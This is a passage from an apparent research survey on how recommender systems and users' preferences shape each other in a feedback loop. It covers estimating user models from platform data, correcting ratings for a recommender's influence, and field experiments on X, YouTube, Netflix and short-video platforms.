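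The function g can partly account for such effects. If someone rates a song 0.6 under the label "picked for you" and 0.4 under "not your usual style", a modeller can set the preference at 0.5 and let each label shift the rating by 0.1. This works if the shifts are regular. If the rating also depends on the previous song, the other titles on the screen and the reason for asking, g needs another term for each. With enough terms, the equations will fit almost any behaviour, but x will predict very little by itself. Proving that x is stable would then reveal almost nothing about what the person would choose elsewhere.

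This is probably a bigger problem for some tastes than for others. Someone who has loved an opera for twenty years is likely to say so however they are asked, while someone scrolling past a new kind of video may have no opinion until prompted for one. Researchers who claim that preferences drifted should therefore specify both the baseline and how they measured preference. For songs, they could ask people to rate unlabelled recordings outside the app, some weeks after last hearing them. If the recommender's effect appeared only inside the app, that would be evidence that it came from the presentation and not from a lasting change in taste.

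## Estimating the user model from platform data

The forecasts so far depend on a few unknown numbers, such as how strongly content shifts a user's preference and how strongly the anchor pulls it back. Large platforms have years of records from which to estimate these numbers, but the recommender chose what to show each user based on its own estimate of the preference under study. Because of this, even unlimited records may not be enough to estimate them.

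### The trouble with data from a working loop

Engineers call the task closed-loop identification, which means estimating how a plant works from data gathered while a controller is acting on it. Suppose that a user follows averaging with a neutral anchor, and that the recommender always shows content 0.8 times as extreme as the user's current preference. Each step then multiplies the preference by

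1 − α − γ + 0.8γ.

This factor is 0.82 both for a user with α = γ = 0.15 and for a user with α = 0.18 and γ = 0, whom content doesn't affect. The two users' records follow the same pattern however long they are, even if the platform can observe preferences directly. Random events in the users' lives don't help tell them apart, because the recommender responds to the resulting preference in the same fixed way. But if the platform switched to content three times as extreme as the user's preference, a slight leaning would grow by 15 per cent per step in the first user and shrink by 18 per cent in the second.

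The platform can separate the two cases by adding variation that has nothing to do with the user. If it makes some items a little more or less extreme at random, users with the same preference see different things, and later differences between them reveal γ. The standard error of the estimate is roughly

(random fluctuation in preference)/(random variation in content × √observations).

If the fluctuation and the variation in content both have a standard deviation of 0.1, a standard error of 0.03 requires about 1,100 observations. If the standard deviation of the content is 0.5 instead, about 45 are enough.

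Sufficiently varied inputs are called "persistently exciting". *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (Sattar, Jedra and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial whose examples include changing preferences, makes this precise by adding up the squared variation in the data in each direction and taking the smallest total. If this total keeps growing as data accumulate, every parameter can eventually be estimated. The tutorial proves that, with suitably random inputs and enough observations, the smallest total is very likely to be at least a quarter of the number of observations. In the example above, it is zero because the content is always exactly 0.8 times the preference.

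A well-tuned recommender provides little variation in the items a user sees. In the two-item loop with a = 4, a user who has settled at 0.48 sees 98 per cent of items from one side. Estimating γ from this user takes about 12 times as much data as it would with an even random mix.

The items shown must also vary in a way that distinguishes the candidate user models. For example, the predictions of averaging and biased assimilation differ most clearly for disliked items, which a good recommender seldom shows.

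### Identical clicks, different drift

A platform observes clicks, not preferences, so a modeller has to estimate both f, which describes how preferences change, and g, which describes how they produce clicks. Chandrasekaran and colleagues do this with preliminary trials. The function g can also change, as in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, where users cut back on clicking.

A constant g can also hide the size of the drift. As in the discussion of outrage, let c be how strongly engagement follows agreement, so that a user with preference x clicks on a positive item with probability (1 + cx)/2. Suppose two users start at neutral. The first has c = 1, a neutral anchor and α = γ = 0.15. The second has c = 0.5, γ = 0.30 and no anchor. For both, cx keeps 70 per cent of its old value at each step and moves by 0.15 towards the side of the latest item. Their click probabilities are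 therefore identical after any sequence of recommendations, so no experiment with the feed could distinguish them by their clicks, even though the second user's preference drifts twice as far from neutral.

If the platform shows only positive items, both users end up clicking 75 per cent of them. But the first user's preference has moved from 0 to 0.5, and the second user's has moved to 1.

This ambiguity does not affect the stability forecast, because the loop gain at neutral, cγa/(α + γ), is a/2 for both users. A platform with a sufficiently varied feed could therefore estimate from clicks when a neutral preference would become unstable, but not how far preferences would then move. To measure that distance, it would need evidence about preferences from outside the loop, such as a survey.

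### Recovering a preference that each rating changes

Ratings are more informative than clicks, but asking someone to watch and rate a film may change their taste in films. Dean and Morgenstern study when a user's initial preference can still be recovered. They prove that, under their rule of biased assimilation, it is locally recoverable if the items shown "span" the space of preferences, meaning that a weighted sum of the items can produce any list of preferences. If each list has 20 numbers, the system must show at least 20 different items. "Locally" means that the ratings distinguish the true starting point from others close to it, though perhaps not from one far away.

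In the map example, suppose a user's preference points 30 degrees east of north, η is 0.1, and the platform first shows an item that points due north. The rating is 0.866. A preference 30 degrees west of north would give the same rating, so repeating only this item could never distinguish the two. Showing the item also turns the preference to about 28 degrees east of north. An item pointing due east then gets a rating of 0.465, which is positive and so shows that the preference points east. Without the first showing, this rating would have been 0.5. Someone who knows the rule can undo the change, because the first showing divided the ratio of the eastward part to the northward part by exactly 1.1.

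The result is purely theoretical. It requires the platform to know every item's list of numbers, the rule by which preferences change, and η, and to observe ratings without error. Dean and Morgenstern leave noisy ratings to future work, but noise would greatly affect estimates of η. If the platform showed the northern item twice, the rating would rise from 0.866 to 0.885, and without noise the platform could use that rise to calculate η exactly. But on a five-star scale running from −1 to 1, the rise is about a twenty-fifth of a star.

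*Learning Linear Dynamics from Bilinear Observations* (Sattar, Jedra and Dean, 2024) addresses the harder problem of learning the rule itself from noisy ratings. It assumes that the rule is linear, as averaging is, and that a rating comes from multiplying the user's list by the item's. Today's rating then depends on today's item paired with each earlier item. The method estimates a weight for every such pairing by ordinary least squares, then reconstructs the rule from the weights. It can recover the rule only up to a change of coordinates, much as clicks left the scale of preference undetermined in the example above.

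With enough data, the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of ratings if items are drawn independently at random and each item's effect on the user fades. Whether the effect fades in this setting depends only on the user, so an averaging user can meet this condition even if the loop with a recommender would be unstable.

The number of weights is the square of how many numbers describe each item, multiplied by how many earlier items still matter. With 20 numbers per item and a memory of ten items, the model has 20 × 20 × 10 = 4,000 weights. Least squares requires at least as many ratings as weights, so one person would have to rate more than 4,000 randomly chosen items. Pooling ratings from many people would reduce the number needed from each, but only if they all changed in the same way. The paper's experiments used synthetic data with three numbers per item.

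### Removing the recommender's influence from old ratings

Platforms would rather use the data they already have. Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, try to recover what users would have rated without a recommender from a single snapshot of their ratings. Their method breaks the table of ratings into patterns, such as a tendency for the same people to like westerns and war films. They assume that the recommender amplifies each pattern according to its strength, s. At the setting they use for real data, the observed strength is

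s/(1 − s²).

A pattern of strength 0.5 then appears as 0.67, and one of strength 0.9 as 4.74. The stronger pattern looks about seven times as strong as the weaker one, when it is actually less than twice as strong. The method inverts this formula to recover the actual strengths.

Sinha and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and existing user ratings. They scored each dataset by the share of ratings that seemed to be influenced by a recommender. The score was 4 to 5 per cent for a collection of jokes with no recommender, 27 per cent for Netflix, and 28 to 38 per cent for three versions of MovieLens. In MusicLab, an online music experiment, it was 11 per cent when people couldn't see how often others had downloaded a song and 15 per cent when they could.

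This ordering is plausible, but nobody knows the true preferences behind the real ratings. Sinha and colleagues also chose the setting that separated affected ratings from unaffected ones most sharply, so the scores are better for comparing datasets than for measuring influence. The method also treats true preferences as fixed and the recommender's contribution as an addition to them, so it can't represent a recommender changing someone's taste.

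Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, correct a different error, which arises because people mostly rate items the recommender predicts they will like. Suppose 1,000 horror fans would give a film five stars and 1,000 other people would give it two. If the recommender shows it to 900 of the fans and 100 of the others, the average recorded rating is 4.7, although the average across everybody would be 3.5. Their method weights each rating by one over the probability that the recommender would show that person the film. Each fan's rating then counts 1.11 times and each of the others' counts ten times, which brings the average back to 3.5.

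The method fails if some of these probabilities are zero, for example because a platform never recommends the same film to someone twice. Krauth and colleagues fill such gaps with ratings from other times, assuming that a recommendation has the same effect on a rating whenever it occurs. Preference drift would violate that assumption. They suggest letting preferences vary with time, but in a feedback loop, preferences vary with what people have seen. In their tests, all in simulation, their approach produced better recommendations than earlier corrections did. This is useful to a platform, but recommendation quality doesn't measure the recommender's effect on its users.

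Weighting could in principle be extended to whole histories, but the weights soon become very large. If a news recommender shows positive articles 95 per cent of the time, estimating the effect of a random feed over 20 articles would require readers who happened to see about ten positive and ten negative ones. Only about one reader in 93 million would see exactly ten of each, and that reader's history would need a weight of 16 million. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* cites a similarly discouraging result by Zhou and colleagues (2024), who found that a recommender is unlikely to remove bias from ratings if it relies only on past ratings.

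### Predicting the effect of a recommender before its release

Carroll and colleagues account for drift by training a neural network on past recommendations and choices to estimate each user's current preferences. They judge the network by how well its estimates predict the user's next choice. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, they simulate the user's choice after it makes a recommendation, add the recommendation and choice to the history, and repeat.

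The network learned from 7,500 simulated histories of ten steps each, gathered under a mixture of recommenders. It could predict how preferences would develop under a random recommender, and it correctly ranked a manipulative recommender below one with a penalty for shifting preferences. But it overestimated the value of the items users chose under the manipulative recommender. Judged by users' initial preferences, those items were worth −0.08, but the network estimated 1.28. Judged by the preferences users would have developed under a random recommender, they were worth −1.09, but the network estimated 2.05. A platform that relied on these estimates would have picked the better of the two recommenders but badly underestimated the harm done by the other.

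The method also needs a formula for how preferences produce choices. Results were similar when Carroll and colleagues deliberately used a somewhat wrong formula, and errors in predicting choices helped to show how wrong it was. But the example of the two users with identical clicks would produce no such errors. All the users were simulated, and Carroll and colleagues expect that real people might require much more, and more varied, data.

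A more recent approach replaces handwritten rules with language models that simulate users. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 of these agents scrolled through recommendations for only action and horror films, then rated 500 randomly chosen films. They tended to rate those two genres higher, particularly after viewing more than 20 pages. This resembles the mere-exposure effect, but a language model may have learned about that effect from its training text, so the experiment can't show how strongly real viewers respond. *SimUSER* also says the approach needs further validation on other datasets.

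### How uncertainty changes the forecast

For a user with a neutral anchor in the two-item loop, the threshold is a = (α + γ)/γ, which is one divided by content's share of the total pull. Suppose researchers know only that this share is between 0.1 and 0.5. The table shows what they could predict about a recommender with a = 4.

| Content's share, γ/(α + γ) | Threshold for a | Loop gain at a = 4 | Where a neutral user settles |
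|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 0.20 or −0.20 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.36 or −0.36 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.48 or −0.48 |

The same recommender could leave this user's preference unchanged or move it almost halfway to either extreme. If every share in the range were equally likely, the neutral preference would have a 62.5 per cent chance of being unstable.

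Better estimates would be most valuable for recommenders with a between 2 and 10. If a is below 2, the neutral preference is stable for every share in the table, and if a is above 10, it is unstable for all of them. The same error also matters more when content has less influence. With a margin of 0.05 either way, an estimate of 0.2 puts the threshold between 4 and 6.7, but an estimate of 0.1 puts it between 6.7 and 20.

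An accurate average can mislead too. If that content's share is 0.1 for half of users and 0.5 for the other half, the average of 0.3 implies a threshold of 3.3. A platform with a = 3 might therefore consider itself safe, but half of its users would be past their own threshold of 2 and would drift to 0.43 or −0.43.

### Measurements that would narrow the range

Randomly assigning feeds would break the link between what people see and what they already like. To estimate how strongly content changes preferences, a platform could give different groups fixed mixes, with perhaps 10, 50 or 90 per cent of items from one side. Using more than two mixes could show whether the response is proportional. The platform could also vary the exploitation parameter between groups to find the value at which neutral users begin to split.

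Surveys would measure users' preferences, which clicks don't. They should take place outside the app and without the recommender's labels. If answers vary between people with a standard deviation of 0.3, a study needs about 565 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average shift of 0.05. But the average doesn't change if neutral users split evenly between the two sides, so the surveys would have to follow the same people over time.

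Following people after exposure ends would help to estimate the anchor. Suppose two neutral users have γ = 0.15, but one has an anchor of α = 0.15 and the other has no anchor. After two positive items, their preferences are 0.26 and 0.28, a difference that a survey could hardly detect. After ten steps without content, the anchored user's preference has fallen to 0.05, while the other's is still 0.28. Their thresholds are a = 2 and a = 1, so the anchor determines whether a recommender with a = 1.5 is stable. A study that stopped at the end of exposure would miss this difference between the users.

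### What outside researchers can obtain

Platforms can run such studies whenever they choose, but outside researchers usually cannot. Barlacchi and colleagues list platform policies and short observation windows among the main constraints on research with real users.

In the European Union, the main legal route to platform data is Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can apply through a national regulator for non-public data if their project concerns systemic risks in the EU. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The detailed application rules took effect on 29 October 2025. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request if it doesn't have the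 data, or if access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. A separate provision covers publicly accessible data.

The detailed rules mention individual histories of exposure and engagement, data used for personalisation, and the results of A/B tests, in which a platform randomly assigns users to different versions of its service. The A/B tests are likely to be the most useful of these for estimating a user model. Exposure histories alone would give outsiders the same closed-loop data that platforms already struggle to interpret, though they would be more useful if they included the probability with which the recommender chose each item.

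Article 40 provides access to data but does not require a platform to run a new experiment or survey its users. Article 38 requires these platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling. People who choose that version may differ from those who don't, so comparing the two groups would not isolate the recommender's effect. Researchers who want random assignment still need either a platform's cooperation or volunteers whose feeds they can alter themselves.

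## What experiments on real platforms find about drift

Researchers have assigned feeds at random without a platform's help by paying people to change their settings, writing browser extensions that rearrange posts, and building imitation platforms. Most of the large experiments concern politics, and they find small shifts in attitudes or none. Weak influence, strong anchors and short exposure could each explain this, so the details of an experiment matter more than the size of its main effect.

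Four experiments measured people's attitudes as well as their behaviour. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) changed what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 US election, using five ranking methods meant to improve relations between political opponents. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared X's algorithmic feed with its chronological feed, which shows only accounts the user follows, by paying people to use one or the other. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) varied the political slant of suggestions on a purpose-built site resembling YouTube. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) moved posts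 expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down in people's X feeds.

| Experiment | People | Exposure | Comparison | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 | Up to six months | New ranking methods or the usual feed | Gap in warmth between own party and the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees out of 100 |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 | Seven weeks | Algorithmic or chronological feed | Turning the algorithm on made views 0.12 standard deviations more conservative; turning it off had no significant effect |
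| Liu and colleagues | 8,883 | About 23 minutes | Mainly slanted or balanced suggestions | Mostly undetectable, with exceptions of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 | One week | Fewer or more hostile posts, or the usual feed | Warmth towards the other party rose by 2.1 degrees with fewer and fell by 2.5 with more |

### Turning the algorithm on and off

Averaging with an anchor makes a precise prediction about the experiment on X. Suppose a user's preference follows x′ = α(x₀ − x) + γ(r − x), where r is the average content of the feed, and has settled under one feed before the user moves to the other. If the averages of the two feeds are r₁ and r₂, the preference moves in time T by

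γ(r₂ − r₁)/(α + γ) × (1 − e^(−(α + γ)T)).

Swapping r₁ and r₂ changes only the sign. Turning the algorithm on and turning it off should therefore have equal and opposite effects.

Turning the algorithm on shifted users' political views, but turning it off did not measurably shift them back. Among about 1,200 people who had been using the chronological feed, turning the algorithm on shifted an index of policy priorities and views on current events by 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction. Among about 3,800 who had been using the algorithm, turning it off shifted the index by 0.02 standard deviations, also in the conservative direction. The p-value for the second effect implies a 95 per cent interval of about −0.03 to 0.06, which excludes a reversal a third as large as the first effect.

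The accounts people follow probably explain part of the difference. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm showed more posts by political activists and fewer by news organisations. People who turned it on began to follow conservative activists, whose posts would then also appear in their chronological feeds. By the end of the experiment, those feeds would have contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People who turned the algorithm off kept following the same accounts, and the share of conservative posts they saw did not change significantly.

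So the experiment doesn't refute averaging, but it does show that the feed setting alone doesn't determine what a user sees. The list of followed accounts also affects what appears next, so a model should include it in the state. Without it, the model would predict a recovery that did not occur.

This is a form of dependence on early history, but it need not involve two stable equilibria, as the two-item loop does. A second equilibrium would hold a user's views in place indefinitely, whereas an anchor might bring them back over months. An experimenter could measure how much the list matters by restoring some users' old lists when turning the algorithm off. The asymmetry could also come from initial differences between the two groups, since users had chosen their own feeds. Chronological users were older and more likely to have a degree, for example. The asymmetry remained after Gauthier and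 colleagues adjusted for such differences, but they accept that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could contribute.

Their result also suggests a different way to interpret some well-known null results. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds. Those users saw substantially different political content and used the platforms less, but the researchers detected no effect on their polarisation or political attitudes. Related experiments that removed reshared posts or showed less from like-minded sources also found no effect on political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues point out that turning an algorithm off cannot reveal effects that persist without it. This is a fair objection to concluding that Meta's algorithms never influenced anyone. But on X, turning the algorithm on did not affect hostility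 between the parties, and neither did turning it off, so there is no sign of a lasting effect on hostility that the followed accounts could explain.

Leaving a platform altogether is a better test of whether people return to an anchor, because it also removes the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. That fits a return towards an anchor, but people who leave Facebook also change how they spend their time and where they get their news.

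### Do users split or shift together?

Unlike an average position on a liberal-to-conservative scale, measures of hostility between parties can show whether a recommender has split neutral users between the two sides, because hostility rises when users move outwards on either side. Gauthier and colleagues estimated that turning the algorithm on changed a combined measure of this hostility and partisanship by −0.004 standard deviations. They found that policy views shifted in one direction, reflecting the kind of content the algorithm promoted.

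The shift also seems to have depended on people's initial views. Under the algorithm, the conservative share of political posts rose from 5.4 to 9.3 per cent for Democrats and from 52.4 to 54.2 per cent for Republicans and independents. The share rose more for Democrats, but their views hardly moved, and the effect came mainly from Republicans and independents. Simple averaging would not predict this, and neither would biased assimilation, under which Democrats should have moved away from the conservative posts. The pattern fits better with Grünter and colleagues' assumption that people give less weight to content far from their own opinion. However, the experiment was too small to compare the groups reliably, and conservative posts were still rare in Democrats' feeds.

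Liu and colleagues came closer to testing whether a neutral preference is stable. They chose people with moderate views on gun control or the minimum wage and randomly gave each a liberal or conservative video to start with. After each video, the site offered four more. The balanced version offered two from each side, while the slanted version offered three from the same side as the last video and one from the other. Each person watched up to five videos.

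If people choose at random, the first video soon has little effect on which videos they see, even in the slanted version. For two viewers who start on opposite sides, the chances of seeing a conservative video differ by 50 percentage points at the second video, then by 25, 12.5 and about 6. In terms of content, the loop has a gain of 0.5, so it can't sustain a split unless the viewers' own choices reinforce it. Viewers did choose their own side slightly more often than chance, by 4 to 5 percentage points among those with strong views. Moderates in the slanted version ended up with opinions slightly closer to their first video, while those in the balanced version showed no discernible difference.

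A fourth study tested the "rabbit hole", in which recommendations become steadily more extreme. It assigned 1,032 people to fixed sequences of minimum-wage videos that either grew more extreme or stayed at the same level. The increase in extremity had no detectable effect on attitudes.

### What a short experiment could have detected

The first three of these studies could reliably detect shifts in attitudes of 0.02 to 0.04 on the 0-to-1 scale caused by the slanted algorithm. Liu and colleagues argue that this was sensitive enough, partly because changing the first video had effects two or three times as large.

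Under averaging, though, the algorithm's effect should be much smaller than the first video's. Suppose again that viewers choose at random and that each video moves opinion by the same small amount towards its own side. Over a session, starting on the conservative side instead of the liberal one replaces the equivalent of 1.94 liberal videos with conservative ones. Changing the suggestions from balanced to slanted replaces only 0.47 of a video. The algorithm's effect should therefore be about a quarter of the first video's. That is half to three-quarters of the smallest effect the studies could reliably detect, so they could easily have missed it.

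Small effects could also accumulate. This design could not detect a difference of 0.002 per session, but a hundred such sessions would move someone by 0.2 if nothing pulled them back. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out effects of months or years of exposure, or effects on a small group of susceptible people. They argue that the mass radicalisation described in popular claims about YouTube should have some detectable effect within 23 minutes. The comparable experiments they reviewed had a median exposure to persuasive material of 101 seconds, and many found strong effects. This is a good argument against recommendations rapidly transforming most viewers, but it has little bearing on slow drift.

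They also cite a longer experiment by Haroon and colleagues on more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users. Nudges increased how much balanced news people watched (the input, in control terms) but had no detectable effect on their attitudes (the measured preference). Longer exposure therefore does not guarantee a visible effect.

### Weak influence or a strong anchor?

Effects can be small because the feed has little influence or because the user has a strong anchor, but the long-term drift differs greatly between the two cases. The table compares two users who move to a feed whose average content is 1 higher than before. One has a strong anchor (α = 0.45 and γ = 0.05 per week), and the other has no anchor (γ is about 0.015).

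| | Shift after two weeks | After seven weeks | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong anchor | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Weak influence, no anchor | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.53 |

A study that surveyed people only at seven weeks would find no difference between these users. An additional survey, either at two weeks or some weeks after the old feed returned, could begin to tell them apart.

The available experiments are weak evidence that effects level off. Piccardi and colleagues changed feeds for a week and found an effect of about 2 degrees on feelings towards the other party, while Stray and colleagues changed them for months and found an effect of 1.5. If feelings had kept drifting at the first week's rate, the longer experiment should have found a far larger effect. But the two are hard to compare because the longer one used different ranking methods and altered feeds only on desktop computers,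 although people mostly use social media on their phones.

Stray and colleagues also suspect that they measured equilibrium effects, because industry experience suggests that users take about three months to adjust to a change in an algorithm. That is a reasonable guess about platform use, but it might not apply to political feelings. The effect was also small, at about 0.03 standard deviations. Two of the five ranking methods had significant effects on their own, both close to 0.04 standard deviations. One promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, and the other added news from reliable sources across the political spectrum.

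None of the four experiments tested for a return to the anchor by surveying people some time after their normal feeds were restored. Piccardi and colleagues held their last survey the day after their experiment ended. Changing people's exposure to hostile posts immediately affected how angry and sad they said they felt while scrolling. By the final survey, which asked about the previous week in a different way, this effect was no longer significant. The researchers conclude that the emotional effect was probably short-lived, whereas the change in warmth towards the other party was still there.

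### More exposure, more drift?

Control theory predicts that drift grows with exploitation, sometimes abruptly. Testing this would require comparing several levels of personalisation, but these political experiments mostly compared two settings or different kinds of content.

Piccardi and colleagues come nearest, because they both reduced and increased the amount of hostile content. One group saw 91 per cent less of it than its control group, and the other saw 23 per cent more. If feelings responded in proportion, the first group's gain of 2.1 degrees would imply a loss of about 0.5 degrees in the second. The estimated loss was 2.5 degrees. This might mean that adding hostile posts has more effect than removing them, but the data are also compatible with a proportional response, because the 95 per cent interval for the loss runs from 0.2 to 4.8 degrees.

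The longer experiment casts doubt on a different assumption, that a platform's existing feed already maximises engagement. The new ranking methods reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, as one would expect if those feeds were well tuned. On X they increased it by 0.32 minutes. A model that treats X's recommender as an optimal controller of time spent would therefore rest on a false assumption, at least for these users. Participants across the three platforms reported slightly worse experiences with the new feeds, so the extra time on X doesn't show that people liked them more.

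### Separating the recommender from the user

When someone watches a lot of partisan videos, the recommender may have led them to those videos or may have supplied what they wanted. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) used automated accounts to tell these apart. For each of 125 real viewing histories, four bots watched the same 60 videos from it, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the real person's history, while the others followed simple rules, such as always playing the top suggestion in the sidebar.

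The bots that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the real people had watched. The gap was small for people who mostly watched centrist content and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. The videos did not become noticeably more partisan as the bots kept following recommendations.

In the two-item loop, this would be strong evidence against the recommender as the cause of extreme preferences. A user with a neutral anchor can settle away from neutral only if the feed is more extreme than the user. For example, at a = 4, a preference stays at 0.48 only if the average item is at 0.96. If YouTube offers heavy partisans something milder than they would choose, something else must be keeping their tastes where they are, such as a non-neutral anchor, friends or channels they subscribe to.

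A weakness of the comparison is that the real histories came from people who had already used YouTube, perhaps for years. If its recommendations had already changed their tastes, the method would count those changed tastes as their own preferences. The bots had no tastes to change, so the experiment could measure only what the recommender did next. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also note that YouTube changed its algorithm substantially in 2019, and their results apply only to the later version.

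A second experiment measured how fast the recommender learns, which is k in the two-item loop. Bots that had watched mostly far-right videos switched to moderate ones. The sidebar stopped reflecting the old viewing after about 30 moderate videos, whether the bot had watched 30 or 120 videos before switching. The homepage adapted more slowly, particularly after the longer history, and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 moderate ones. One user can therefore face two controllers with different speeds on the same site, which a model with a single k would not capture.

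Bots can also reveal a slant in the feed that users' behaviour doesn't explain. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* compares what TikTok showed to bots with what views, likes and similar figures would predict, to check whether popularity explained a Republican skew. As with YouTube, this comparison measures the input to the user. Forecasting drift would also require knowing how people respond to that input.

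### Films, news and short videos

Tastes in entertainment might be easier to change than political views, and platforms run large experiments on them. But these experiments usually record what people watch or read without measuring whether their tastes have changed.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* reports the most revealing field experiment, run on one of China's largest short-video platforms. For a week in 2022, the platform gave a small ranking boost to videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. The boost applied only between 1 and 5 a.m., and only until a user had been shown one such video. The 100,000 users eligible for the boost spent 14.75 per cent more time on the app during those hours, and 2.18 per cent more overall, than 100,000 users who were not eligible.

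Overall use stayed 0.8 to 1.0 per cent higher for six weeks after the campaign and then returned to normal, but late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher in the eighth week. Eligible users' recommendations also changed. Games made up about 4 per cent of recommendations in the control group. Their share was almost 4 per cent larger among eligible users, and the increase lasted through the following eight weeks. The share of videos about books fell by 2.4 per cent.

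The paper's explanation is that the platform had underestimated demand for celebrity content, and that people's reactions to the boosted videos corrected its estimates. On this account, the platform's estimates (z) changed but users' preferences (x) did not. The steady change in recommendations after the boost ended supports this. Users also played a larger share of the videos they were shown in almost every category, which is easier to explain by better matching of videos to users than by a new fondness for celebrities.

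Some of the evidence points the other way. Celebrity entertainment gained less than games, and its share was up 1.5 per cent during the campaign but only 0.6 per cent afterwards. The rise in late-night use outlasted the rise in overall use, as it might if people had formed a habit of staying up. The platform could have separated learning from a change in taste by showing both groups the same unpersonalised videos after the campaign and comparing their reactions.

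Either way, overall use eventually recovered, as it would in a loop with a single stable equilibrium.

Whether personalisation narrows what people consume depends on what it is compared with. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) estimates how Netflix viewing would change under other recommenders, using a statistical model checked against a randomised experiment. Random recommendations would reduce engagement by 16 per cent and barely increase the overall diversity of viewing. Recommending whatever is popular would reduce engagement by 12 per cent and make viewing much less diverse. In an A/B test on a news site, *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) likewise found that readers with personalised recommendations explored a broader range of articles per day than readers with the site's standard system. That system gave a lot of weight to popularity,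 so a comparison with random articles might have come out differently.

A random baseline can be hard to create even on a live platform. In the experiment in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), the platform replaced some users' estimated tastes with tastes drawn at random each day. This is close to the baseline in Rossi and colleagues' model, but these users also saw posts that were less popular overall. Any change in their behaviour could therefore come from the loss of personalisation or from the posts' lower popularity.

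Netflix has also run an experiment that could measure drift with little modification. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) describes a control group that kept an old version of the recommender while other members received each improvement made during 2025. The experiment measured how plays were spread across titles, but surveys of both groups' tastes would show whether better personalisation causes more drift. Because both groups had personalised recommendations, this would be closer to the effect of raising *a* than a comparison between personalised recommendations and none.

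### Forecasting people the model has not seen

To test a closed-loop model convincingly, researchers would fit it to one group of users, forecast how another group's preferences would change under a different recommender, and then run the experiment. None of the experiments described here followed this procedure. In each, researchers estimated the effects of a change after making it.

*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) fits a model to observed data on which prominent accounts people retweet, then simulates what would happen if a chronological feed replaced the platform's curation. In the simulation, engagement falls on average and spreads more evenly across the accounts that users already retweet. But engagement rises in about a third of the months simulated, so a forecast based on one month could have the wrong sign.

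This forecasts engagement and doesn't measure what users come to prefer. It also assumes that people would view as many posts as before and be just as likely to keep engaging with the same accounts. The experiment on X gives some reason to doubt the first assumption, because people who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed were less likely to cut down their use of X. The simulation shows people only accounts they have already retweeted, so it can't represent the new follows that seem to have made the algorithm's influence last.

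Researchers could use the experiment on X to test a model by fitting it to the people who kept their original feeds, then forecasting the views of those who switched. A model with only an anchor and a feed setting would fail because it would forecast equal and opposite effects, but one that also included followed accounts might succeed.

Such a test should evaluate forecasts for groups, not individuals. A difference of 0.12 standard deviations between two groups of equal size accounts for less than 0.5 per cent of the variation in people's views, so a model that ignored the feed would predict individuals' views almost as well as one that had the feed's effect exactly right.
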